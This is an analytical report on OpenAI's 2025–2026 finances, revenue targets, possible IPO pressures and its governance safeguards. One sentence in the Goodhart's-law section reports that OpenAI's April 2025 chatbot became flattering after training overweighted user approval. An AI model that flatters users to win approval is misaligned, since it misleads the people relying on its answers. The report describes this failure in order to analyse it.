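OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times, and had revenue of $13 billion, so it spent roughly $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. The newspaper also reported an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was about $10 billion. Costs that quarter were therefore about $23.5 billion, or $2.35 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent less per dollar of revenue than in 2025, but it lost almost two-thirds as much in that one quarter as in the whole of 2025.

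### What OpenAI spends its money on

Stan relays the newspaper's breakdown for 2025. The last column divides each cost by that year's revenue.

| Cost in 2025 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | about $19bn | $1.46 |
| Sales and marketing | close to $6bn | $0.46 |
| Everything else, including running the models for users | about $9bn | $0.69 |

The research and development row combines the cost of the compute that trains new models and the pay of the people who build them into one figure. All three rows include staff costs, so the table doesn't show the total wage bill. The last row is easier to interpret, because Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on answering users in 2025, which would account for nearly all of that row.

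The best figures for 2026 are in documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Dina summarises. They give an adjusted operating loss, which excludes share-based pay. That pay had risen to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界. Adding it to the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion gives the Financial Times's figure of $13.5 billion.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
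|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7bn | $10.0bn | +$3.3bn |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1bn | $10.9bn | +$0.8bn |
| Costs before share-based pay | $16.8bn | $20.9bn | +$4.1bn |

OpenAI added $3.3 billion of revenue in three months, its best quarter so far, but its costs rose by $4.1 billion. Management can point out that the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but the total loss grew, and the company has to fund that total.

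OpenAI's cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, is on course to be $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with the company's finances. In February the company had forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the article, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the 2026 forecast implies a burn of about $41 billion over the other three quarters.

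In 2025 OpenAI's cash burn was much smaller than its loss of about $21 billion, probably because it paid some staff in shares and some suppliers later. In 2026 the cash burn appears to be catching up with the losses. Adjusted losses for the second and third quarters total $21 billion, and the fourth-quarter loss would have to be nearly as large as those two combined for losses to match the cash burn. Yang attributes the cash burn mainly to large compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. Some of that money may be paying for capacity that OpenAI will use later.

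### When extra revenue reduces the loss

The cost of answering users rises with use. If a customer signed a contract worth $10 million a year and the compute to serve it cost $6.7 million, OpenAI's loss would shrink by $3.3 million. If OpenAI could serve the contract with idle machines it had already rented, the only significant added cost would be electricity, and the loss would shrink by nearly the full $10 million. But if OpenAI had to cut its price by 40% to win the customer, it would earn $6 million and spend $6.7 million, so its loss would grow by $0.7 million.

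Usage can also rise faster than revenue. A subscriber on a fixed monthly price who starts giving ChatGPT long tasks raises OpenAI's costs without paying more. OpenAI's summer price cuts had a similar effect, since customers got more computing for each dollar.

OpenAI pays to train a model once, no matter how many customers use it. This is the strongest reason to expect that growth will eventually cover costs. If OpenAI had kept research spending at $19 billion while revenue rose to the $35 billion expected in 2026, that spending would have fallen from $1.46 to 54 cents per dollar of revenue.

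OpenAI has more than doubled the spending that does not automatically rise with sales. In 2025, research, sales and marketing together averaged just over $6 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, even if serving customers used up the whole $10 billion of revenue, OpenAI's other costs were $13.5 billion. At Sacra's estimated gross margin of 33%, they were nearly $17 billion. However, the 2025 and 2026 figures may not classify every cost in the same way.

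It is debatable whether OpenAI could stop training new models. A model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one, and the weak reception of GPT-6.2 suggests that customers notice quickly. If OpenAI must train a new model every few months to keep its customers, training is a recurring cost, even if accountants would call it a fixed one. Management can instead describe training as an investment and say that OpenAI could make a profit by doing less of it.

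### How much OpenAI keeps from each sale

OpenAI's gross profit has to pay for research, sales and everything else, but the company has not published a figure for it. Sacra's estimate of 33% of revenue is the best available. It is reasonably consistent with the breakdown for 2025, because spending $8.4 billion on computing for users would leave about 35% of that year's revenue.

The margin may have improved since. Sacra projected that answering users would cost $14.1 billion in 2026. On revenue of $35 billion, that would leave a margin of about 60% before other direct costs. This cost projection could easily be too low, given the price cuts and the growing use of AI agents, which use much more computing per task than a chatbot uses per answer. The margin for 2026 is probably higher than 33%, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

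The table shows how much extra revenue would have eliminated the third quarter's operating loss if no other cost had increased.

| Gross margin on the extra sales | Extra revenue needed in the quarter |
|---|---|
| 33% | about $41bn |
| 50% | $27bn |
| 70% | about $19bn |

OpenAI's actual revenue that quarter was $10 billion, so even in the most favourable row it would have had to nearly triple its sales. The margin on new paid sales may well be higher than the average, which probably includes the cost of serving more than a billion non-paying users, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI counts that as a direct cost or as marketing.

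Revenue alone doesn't tell a manager which of these rows a new sale belongs in.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96 billion, spending about $1.03 per dollar of revenue. It spent around $6 billion less than OpenAI and earned $7 billion more. The Financial Times calculated that OpenAI's third-quarter loss was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding.

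OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently, but the difference matters less for losses than for revenue. If Anthropic left out its partners' share, as OpenAI does, its revenue and costs would fall by the same amount and its loss would stay at $567 million.

Share-based pay doesn't explain the gap either. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, which implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, while OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. The difference is about $13 billion with or without the adjustments, though the companies may not adjust for the same items. Anthropic also took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent, according to 杨.

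The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic's numbers come from a securities filing and OpenAI's from leaks, and because either company can look better in a single quarter if it did less training than the other. Neither problem seems likely to account for $13 billion. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer free users to serve, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI has also chosen to spend more on research, chips and devices. Anthropic's results show that an AI company can come close to covering its costs while training leading models, so being in the industry does not fully explain OpenAI's losses.

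### What OpenAI has forecast

OpenAI expects revenue to triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. The Information reported the forecast on 1 December, according to trend.at's *OpenAI* (2026). Dina (2026) writes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the Financial Times separately found OpenAI had given investors the same forecast. The $35 billion is about 16% more than an earlier forecast for 2026, but slightly less than the $36 billion in a company presentation from July.

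OpenAI needs little more growth to reach the 2026 figure, but much more to reach $105 billion in 2027. If it enters 2027 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly its level at the end of November, monthly revenue would have to grow by about 11% a month, which would bring annualised revenue to nearly $175 billion by the end of the year. Had OpenAI reached the $70 billion it was aiming for in December, it would have needed growth of only about 6% a month, the rate it managed in the first half of 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that a source told CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong".

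Even if OpenAI meets the forecast and revenue triples, it expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, a ninth less than in 2026. Adding cash burn to revenue gives a rough total for cash spending, which would rise from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027, an increase of about 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, OpenAI would be $35 billion short. Fewer sales need less compute, so at a gross margin of 33% it would save about $23 billion and burn about $52 billion. But if it had already signed compute contracts it could not cancel, it would save almost nothing and burn about $75 billion. OpenAI's compute commitments make its sales targets much more important than they would be at an ordinary software company, which can usually slow its spending when sales fall short.

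### How large the compute commitments are

In February OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The July presentation, prepared for a computing deal and obtained by the Financial Times, put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that "compute and infrastructure" may be a broader category than "compute", so the 43% increase could partly reflect a change of definition. 杨 gives a third figure of about $750 billion for compute agreements through 2030.

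The same presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030 and a total of about $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). OpenAI therefore plans to spend slightly more on compute and infrastructure alone than it expects to receive in revenue over those five years.

OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion over the period, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May. Planned burn could fall while planned compute rose because partners finance much of the construction. If a partner builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, OpenAI pays rent for years instead of paying for construction upfront. This delays the cost but makes it harder to cut. The $278 billion projection predates the reported overshoot in 2026, so it may now be too low.

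### How OpenAI can pay

OpenAI has plenty of money for now. Forlini reports that a source familiar with the company's finances told Fortune it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. 杨 reports cash reserves of more than $100 billion at the end of September. The figures are compatible, but the $130 billion may include assets that are harder to spend than cash.

At this year's burn rate of $45 billion, $130 billion would last just under three years. If OpenAI burns $40 billion in 2027 and the July total still holds, it would burn an average of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. Then $130 billion would run out in the spring of 2029, and $100 billion in late 2028. Sebastian Mallaby's January prediction that OpenAI would run out of money within about 18 months now looks wrong, but investors know the company needs more money well before 2030.

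Investors have been slow to provide the money. Faisal (2026), summarizing a Financial Times story in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reports that OpenAI began seeking $30 billion in September at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. When demand fell short, it reduced the target to as much as $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By the start of December, it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit the rest. A financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

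OpenAI can manage without the missing $9 billion, which would last only about ten weeks at the rate it is now burning cash. The refusals matter more as evidence of how investors value the company. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Two investors thought that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly.

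Borrowing is expensive too, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. Interest would add another cost that revenue has to cover.

An IPO could raise much more than the private round. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion by Dina's account, or $81 billion by Landymore's, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it sold between 5% and 7% of the company. If OpenAI sold 6% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would raise $75 billion, enough for about 20 months at the current burn. At $852 billion, the valuation investors paid in March, selling 6% would raise $51 billion, enough for about 14 months. A listing would also make it easier for OpenAI to sell more shares later and to borrow, since lenders could examine audited accounts.

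Growth affects all of these sources of money. Investors who expect revenue to triple will pay more for each share, so OpenAI can fund the same losses by selling less of the company. This gives managers a financial reason, before the listing, to value revenue more than its direct contribution to profit would justify. That reason holds only while investors believe that growth will lead to profit, and 鲍 reports that some investors linked the IPO's delay to doubts about how the market would value a company that keeps losing money.

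### Why suppliers' shares fell on 4 December

OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, so much of the money it pays suppliers comes from investors. A cloud company such as CoreWeave buys chips from Nvidia, often with borrowed money, and rents them to OpenAI under long contracts. If OpenAI's sales disappoint, investors may give it less money, and OpenAI may try to delay or renegotiate what it has agreed to buy. The Financial Times reports that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business all count on contracts with OpenAI for much of their future revenue. Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI.

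The Wall Street Journal reported flat revenue at OpenAI late on Thursday 3 December. By the close on Friday, CoreWeave had fallen 12%, Nvidia and Broadcom almost 8%, AMD 8% and Intel 7%, according to Deutscher. Prior's *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (2026) lists Oracle among the companies whose shares fell. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the Nasdaq was down 2.4% and the S&P 500 1.4% in afternoon trading.

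Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday. On Friday Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters had reported in November that the regulator was looking into possible accounting issues at Nvidia, which made a late filing more alarming than usual.

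Investors also had wider economic reasons to sell. The United States had lost about 6,000 jobs in November, and traders still put the chance of an interest rate rise that month at 88%, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入目标落空拖累AI芯片股重挫* (2026). The yield on ten-year government bonds was above 5%. Higher rates raise the cost of borrowing to build data centres and reduce the present value of distant profits.

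No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed to the day's losses. CoreWeave fell further than Nvidia even though the bad news about the accounts concerned Nvidia, which suggests that OpenAI's sales mattered. But Nebius and Iren, which compete with CoreWeave, each fell 11%, so investors were also selling shares across the AI computing rental industry.

Anthropic's shares rose 4% according to Deutscher and were roughly flat according to Forlini. Investors evidently did not think customers were abandoning AI. If those customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, chips will still be in demand, but a supplier that has built data centres for OpenAI will have to find another tenant or accept a lower rent.

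## Whether revenue targets and stock market listings shorten a company's horizon

OpenAI now has a financial target for all its staff and expects its shares to trade publicly from 2027. Critics often blame short-sighted management on financial targets or stock market listings. Employees respond to a target because their managers watch it, and managers of a listed company respond in the same way to the numbers investors watch. Economists have good data on listings, but the case against targets like OpenAI's rests more on theory.

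### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Before anyone aims at a number, it rises mainly because the thing it measures has improved. Once people are judged by it, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the original purpose. For example, users' approval was a reasonable sign of a helpful answer until OpenAI gave it too much weight in training, which led to its flattering chatbot of April 2025.

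Revenue is harder to fake than approval, but sales staff can move it from one period to another. Suppose a bank plans to spend $10 million in February on having OpenAI's models rewrite its old software. A salesperson offers 25% off if the bank has the work done in December instead. OpenAI earns $2.5 million less for the same work, but its December revenue rises by $7.5 million, which adds $90 million to an annualised figure based on that month.

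Finance executives have openly described similar methods. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports that companies persuade customers to order more near the end of a quarter, or announce a price rise for the new year so that people buy before it takes effect.

Time-discounted revenue, properly calculated, would be lower with the bank deal. Even at a yearly discount rate of 59%, $10 million in two months is worth about $9.3 million today, more than the $7.5 million on offer. The deal would raise time-discounted revenue only at a yearly rate above 460%. But a manager who takes "time-discounted revenue" to mean "revenue this quarter" will approve it.

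Staff can also raise time-discounted revenue by writing a more optimistic forecast. Brockman's six-month horizon limits this, because a team that promises sales by June will soon have to show them. But a shorter horizon also means a team gains more by pulling sales forward, so OpenAI has to accept some of one problem to limit the other.

### Work that the measure misses

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a different problem, which can arise even when nobody manipulates the measure.

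An engineer at OpenAI might divide her week between adapting a model for an insurer and testing a training method that might make models much cheaper in three years. Her manager will see the insurer's payments by the summer, but may not know for years whether the other work was any good. If her bonus depends on revenue, every hour she spends on the training method costs her money, so she will move her time towards the insurer, perhaps until she has none left for the method. The insurer's money is real and she has done nothing dishonest, but OpenAI has lost work it wanted.

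Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary, and that effort spent on one task leaves less for another. Under these assumptions, an employer that needs both tasks done but can measure only one may do best to pay no bonus for the measured task. A weaker reward for revenue would help the engineer's manager, but a more accurate revenue figure would not.

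They also suggested dividing the work between people. One employee can do the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, while another does the rest on a salary. Brockman did something similar when he exempted drug development and frontier reasoning research from the six-month horizon. By this theory, neglect is most likely in teams that do both kinds of work, such as a product team that must sell new features and repair unreliable code. The severity of the neglect depends on whether OpenAI ties pay or compute to the measure, which it has not disclosed.

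### Evidence that listed companies become more cautious

A stock market listing could shorten managers' horizons even if investors are not fooled. The economist Jeremy Stein set out the reasoning in 1989. Managers care about today's share price, and investors use current profit to predict future profit because they can't see how much a company ought to invest. A manager can therefore raise the share price by dropping a good project whose costs come before its returns. Investors learn to expect this and discount the profits that companies report. Managers still drop good projects, because a manager who keeps one reports a lower profit, and investors discount that profit as if the project had been dropped.

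Graham and colleagues asked executives whether they behave this way. They received answers from 401 companies and based their main results on the 312 they could identify as public.

- 80% would reduce spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.
- 55% would delay a new project to meet one, even at a small cost in value.
- 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother.

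The survey also described a hypothetical company whose capital costs 12% a year. The company finds a project that returns 16% at the same risk, so it should accept. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. On average, respondents put the chance of accepting the project at 80% if it would leave earnings at exactly $1.90, and at 59% if it would lower them to $1.80.

Willingness to invest fell further, to about 52%, when the company was going to miss its earnings target by 50 cents anyway. A manager who cared only about hitting the target should have been more willing to invest in that case, because the target was already lost. Many executives seem to dislike any fall in earnings. Technology companies were among the most reluctant to take a project that would make them miss.

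Only about one in ten of the people approached replied, and those who said they would cut research might not actually do it. Still, executives have little reason to falsely claim a habit that makes them look bad, so the true figures could be higher.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, used accounts from 2001 to 2011 to compare each listed American company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private companies increased their fixed assets by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, and the listed ones by 3.7%. Private companies also responded more to opportunities, raising investment by about 1.2% of assets when sales growth rose by ten percentage points, compared with 0.3% at listed companies.

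This difference could have many causes, since companies that list are not the same as companies that don't. But Asker and colleagues found no significant gap in responsiveness between listed and private companies in industries where share prices barely react to earnings news. The gap grew as prices became more sensitive, because listed companies changed their behaviour while private ones did not. Stein's theory predicts this pattern, unlike most other explanations.

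The researchers also followed 90 companies that listed only so that existing owners could sell shares, without raising money for the business. Investment fell after those listings, whether or not research and development was counted. The data on private companies did not show research and development separately.

Patents measure long-term research more directly. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares the patents of companies that completed an IPO with those of companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing a company before and after its IPO could mislead, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably do less remarkable work next even if they had stayed private.

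Companies also choose whether to withdraw, and weaker ones may be more likely to do so. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq share index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the market leads some companies to withdraw, but it should have little to do with how inventive a particular company will be over the next five years. Comparing companies that filed in the same year but faced different market conditions is close to a random experiment.

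He found that going public reduced the novelty of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. Companies produced as many patents as before but moved to more conventional projects. Important inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less original work. Companies bought ideas from outside instead, and acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after the IPO.

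The draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), used 1,488 completed and 323 withdrawn filings from 1985 to 2003 and estimated that novelty fell by 50%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. The method also measures the effect only for companies whose decision to list depended on the market, so it can't show what happens to a company that would have listed regardless of how the Nasdaq performed.

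### Reasons to doubt that markets are short-sighted

Patents can become less original after a listing without management getting worse. A private company with little money may keep inventing because it can't afford factories and sales offices, and a listing lets it start selling what it has already invented. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Profitability and Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) also compared completed with withdrawn IPOs, in 16 European countries, and used earlier market returns to separate the effect of going public from the choice to do so. Going public raised profitability. Companies sold more per employee and expanded into more countries, which fits a shift from inventing to selling.

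Another recent study, *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025), finds much more investment after a listing. It uses confidential records of large American banks' business loans from 2012 onwards. Four years after an IPO, companies' capital spending and total assets had risen by more than 40% compared with similar companies that stayed private. Banks also charged the newly listed companies 0.38 percentage points less interest, after allowing for the banks' own view of the risk.

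The two studies cover different companies, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Asker and colleagues. The 90 listings in the older study raised no new money, so they isolate the effect of having public shareholders. Almazan and colleagues included companies that listed because they needed money, and found that a large gap between investment and cash earnings made an IPO much more likely, so some of the later growth must reflect plans the companies already had. For a company short of capital, the money from a listing may matter more than the pressure of being listed.

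Researchers also disagree about how listing affects a company's responsiveness to investment opportunities. A study by Vojislav Maksimovic and colleagues found that companies responded more to these opportunities after listing and were more productive in their first years as public companies, according to a summary by a business school's news service (Maryland Smith Research, 2022). *From Private to Public*, a June 2026 presentation about drug companies, described the effect of public markets on the results of research as still unclear (Gupta and Kao, 2026).

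Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?*, also doubts that American companies are too short-term, based on evidence from the whole economy. He points out that critics have made this complaint for at least 40 years. If they were right, the neglected investment should have reduced companies' profits by now, and he finds no such reduction.

Roe (2020) reports in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* that corporate research spending in the United States has risen. Capital investment has fallen, but it has also fallen in countries such as Germany and Japan, where companies face less pressure from shareholders. When he wrote, the five most valuable American companies were Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, all of which spent heavily on research. Investors were also buying shares in new companies that had no profits.

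Roe accepts that some listed companies are short-sighted, but argues that other companies, including private start-ups, take up the work they drop. This is reassuring about the economy as a whole but provides little evidence about any one company. Roe's figures would look the same if OpenAI gave up a promising line of research and a rival finished it.

Anthropic's listing is a recent example of investors paying for distant growth. Its valuation of $1.5 trillion was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If it kept a fifth of that revenue as profit and did not grow, it would take about 110 years to earn its valuation.

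But a high price can also create pressure. When most of a company's value depends on future growth, a small disappointment now can change what investors expect for many years. Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell sharply after a report that sales had been flat for two months. Even investors who look decades ahead can react strongly to a monthly figure, because it is the best evidence they have.

### Facebook's turn to mobile advertising in 2012

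Facebook is a partial precedent for a large technology company giving revenue more weight around its IPO. It went public in May 2012 at $38 a share. People were moving from computers to phones, where Facebook had only begun to show ads that spring. It warned in its prospectus that its number of users was growing faster than the number of ads it delivered. By September the shares had fallen below $18.

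Facebook kept counting monthly users, which Alex Schultz was still defending as the right goal in 2014. It also started reporting how much of its advertising revenue came from phones, a number investors followed closely. That share rose from almost nothing at the start of 2012 to 23% in the fourth quarter, then to 53% a year later. Facebook's stock passed its IPO price in the summer of 2013.

Facebook kept making long-term investments while it did this. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) notes that it paid $1 billion for Instagram just as it was going public. Instagram had no revenue then and did not show advertisements until late 2013. The purchase also fits Bernstein's finding that listed companies buy new ideas from outside. In 2014 Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion and the virtual reality company Oculus for $2 billion. Virtual reality has since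 cost it tens of billions of dollars.

Facebook's history shows that a company can push hard for revenue around a listing without giving up long-term projects, but one example doesn't establish that this is usual. The games company Zynga, which listed five months before Facebook and also had to follow its customers to phones, lost about three-quarters of its value within a year. Facebook might have built the same mobile business if it had stayed private, since its users were moving to phones anyway.

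Facebook also had two advantages that OpenAI lacks. It had made a profit of $1 billion in 2011, so it could pay for long projects from its own income. Showing one more advertisement on a phone cost it very little, whereas OpenAI has to pay for computing each time it sells more work. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes and could ignore shareholders who disagreed with him. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and it might protect managers from impatient shareholders in much the same way if it chose to.

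### How far the evidence applies to OpenAI

About 71% of the listed companies that Asker and colleagues matched with private ones were in the smallest tenth of listed companies. The study found that listed companies responded less to investment opportunities than private ones did, but the largest tenth of listed companies responded more. OpenAI would be in that largest tenth from its first day of trading, so the study gives little reason to expect a listing to make it slow to invest.

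The private companies in these comparisons are also very different from OpenAI. Asker and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of the larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders, and 83% were managed by a controlling shareholder. Such owners can wait for results if they want to. OpenAI has had to persuade outside investors to fund its losses year after year, and they were already questioning its growth before the memo. Its need for money has probably shortened its horizon already, and it adopted its revenue measure while still private, so the listing may change that horizon less than the research suggests.

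Because OpenAI needs cash, the work of Almazan and colleagues is the better guide to its total investment. A company that burns cash as fast as OpenAI does and has trouble raising more privately may have to cut long-term projects if it can't list. A large IPO could save some of them.

Bernstein's results are more worrying for OpenAI, because he measured the kind of research a company does, not how much it spends. OpenAI could increase its research budget after an IPO and still move towards commercially safer improvements to products that already sell. His finding about inventors leaving may apply less. One possible reason they leave is that a listing lets them sell their shares, and OpenAI's staff have already been able to do that in private sales, including one of about $6.6 billion in October 2025.

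Pressure to raise earnings also leads to different mistakes than pressure to raise revenue. The executives in the survey would cut research because that raises profit at once. Cutting research doesn't raise this quarter's revenue, so a company that investors judge by sales growth is more likely to cut its prices too far or spend too much on selling. After OpenAI lists, shareholders may lose patience with its losses and start to judge it by earnings. Research would then be the most tempting thing to cut, because it was OpenAI's largest expense in 2025 and companies usually have to count such spending as a cost immediately.

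The speed of AI development makes all these studies harder to apply. Bernstein followed each company for five years, while OpenAI released several models in July and had replaced its leading model with GPT-6.2 by early December. A team that plans a chatbot feature two years ahead has to guess what models will be able to do, so a shorter plan may be better. Choosing a six-month plan for that reason is not short-sighted, even if it also pleases investors.

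The speed of model improvement can't explain every choice of horizon, however. OpenAI plans much further ahead when it buys compute, with commitments that run to 2030. The projects most at risk take one to three years and fall outside Brockman's exemptions. A hospital may need more than a year to test and approve a new system, even if models improve every few months. Brockman has named hospitals as a market where OpenAI can earn money and help people, but a team that has to show revenue in six months would do better to sell another coding tool.

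## Whether OpenAI's mission commitments can withstand revenue pressure

Brockman told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission, but he didn't say who should decide which pressures those are. OpenAI's legal agreements settle that question for some decisions, especially those about safety. But the agreements bind directors, not employees. Brockman doesn't sit on a board, and most of the choices that a revenue goal affects never reach one.

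### The agreements of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a new public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to help, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

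After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the company. The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 commitments. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version in full. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone.

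The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with a few exceptions, create new shares that carry votes on directors. None of these powers depends on how much of the company the Foundation owns.

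The Foundation has a separate financial stake, which was worth about $130 billion at the conversion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth about $140 billion and its rights to further shares about $27 billion.

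### Where the mission comes first

On most questions, the law requires OpenAI's directors only to balance the mission with the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. OpenAI's charter is stricter on "safety and security issues", where directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

| Decision | How directors must treat the mission |
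|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | They may consider nothing else |
| How to secure models and systems | They may consider nothing else |
| Prices, advertising and limits for free users | They weigh it against other interests |
| Which commercial products get compute | They weigh it against other interests |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | The Foundation must approve, and its directors owe their duty to the mission |

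Most of what Brockman's memo covers falls under the ordinary balancing rule, which only requires the directors to give the mission some weight. They could approve revenue as the main measure, or let paying customers have new features first, without breaking the agreements. Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue. Suppose a team that studies how to control future models wants 5,000 chips, and a sales team wants the same chips to serve a bank. Directors settling the dispute must ignore the bank's money if this is a safety issue, but can consider it if this is an ordinary question of allocating compute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, asked OpenAI to publish the contract wording that would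 settle such cases. In their earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), the campaigners regretted that the stricter rule for safety issues does not explicitly cover lobbying.

The stricter rule also gives cautious directors more protection than directors of an ordinary company have. A shareholder who lost money because OpenAI delayed a dangerous model would have a weak case against them, since the charter did not allow them to consider that loss.

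### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation enforces the safety rule mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can demand extra precautions or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

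Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up models many other times by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best public evidence that one of OpenAI's safeguards works when it slows the company down. But his published testimony doesn't show which models the committee delayed or for how long. A month's delay to a model that OpenAI needed for its quarterly sales would be much stronger evidence than a week's delay to a minor one.

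The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the same court that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The committee also depends on the company to tell it about problems. After OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident in July, the campaigners could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

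Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They are supposed to serve only the mission as Foundation directors, but balance it with other interests as company directors. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later gave testimony that partly counters this claim.

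The second director who serves only the Foundation is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined its board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Directors who wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen him. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners in October, was more critical, noting that his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement and during an uproar over safety.

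The Foundation also has a financial interest in growth. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $26 billion. By comparison, it planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. Its directors could sincerely argue that a richer Foundation serves humanity better, so the rule against considering shareholders' interests may not stop them from considering the Foundation's own finances. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant in particular could bias the committee towards speed.

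### What *Musk v. Altman* left undecided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company and Altman for betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

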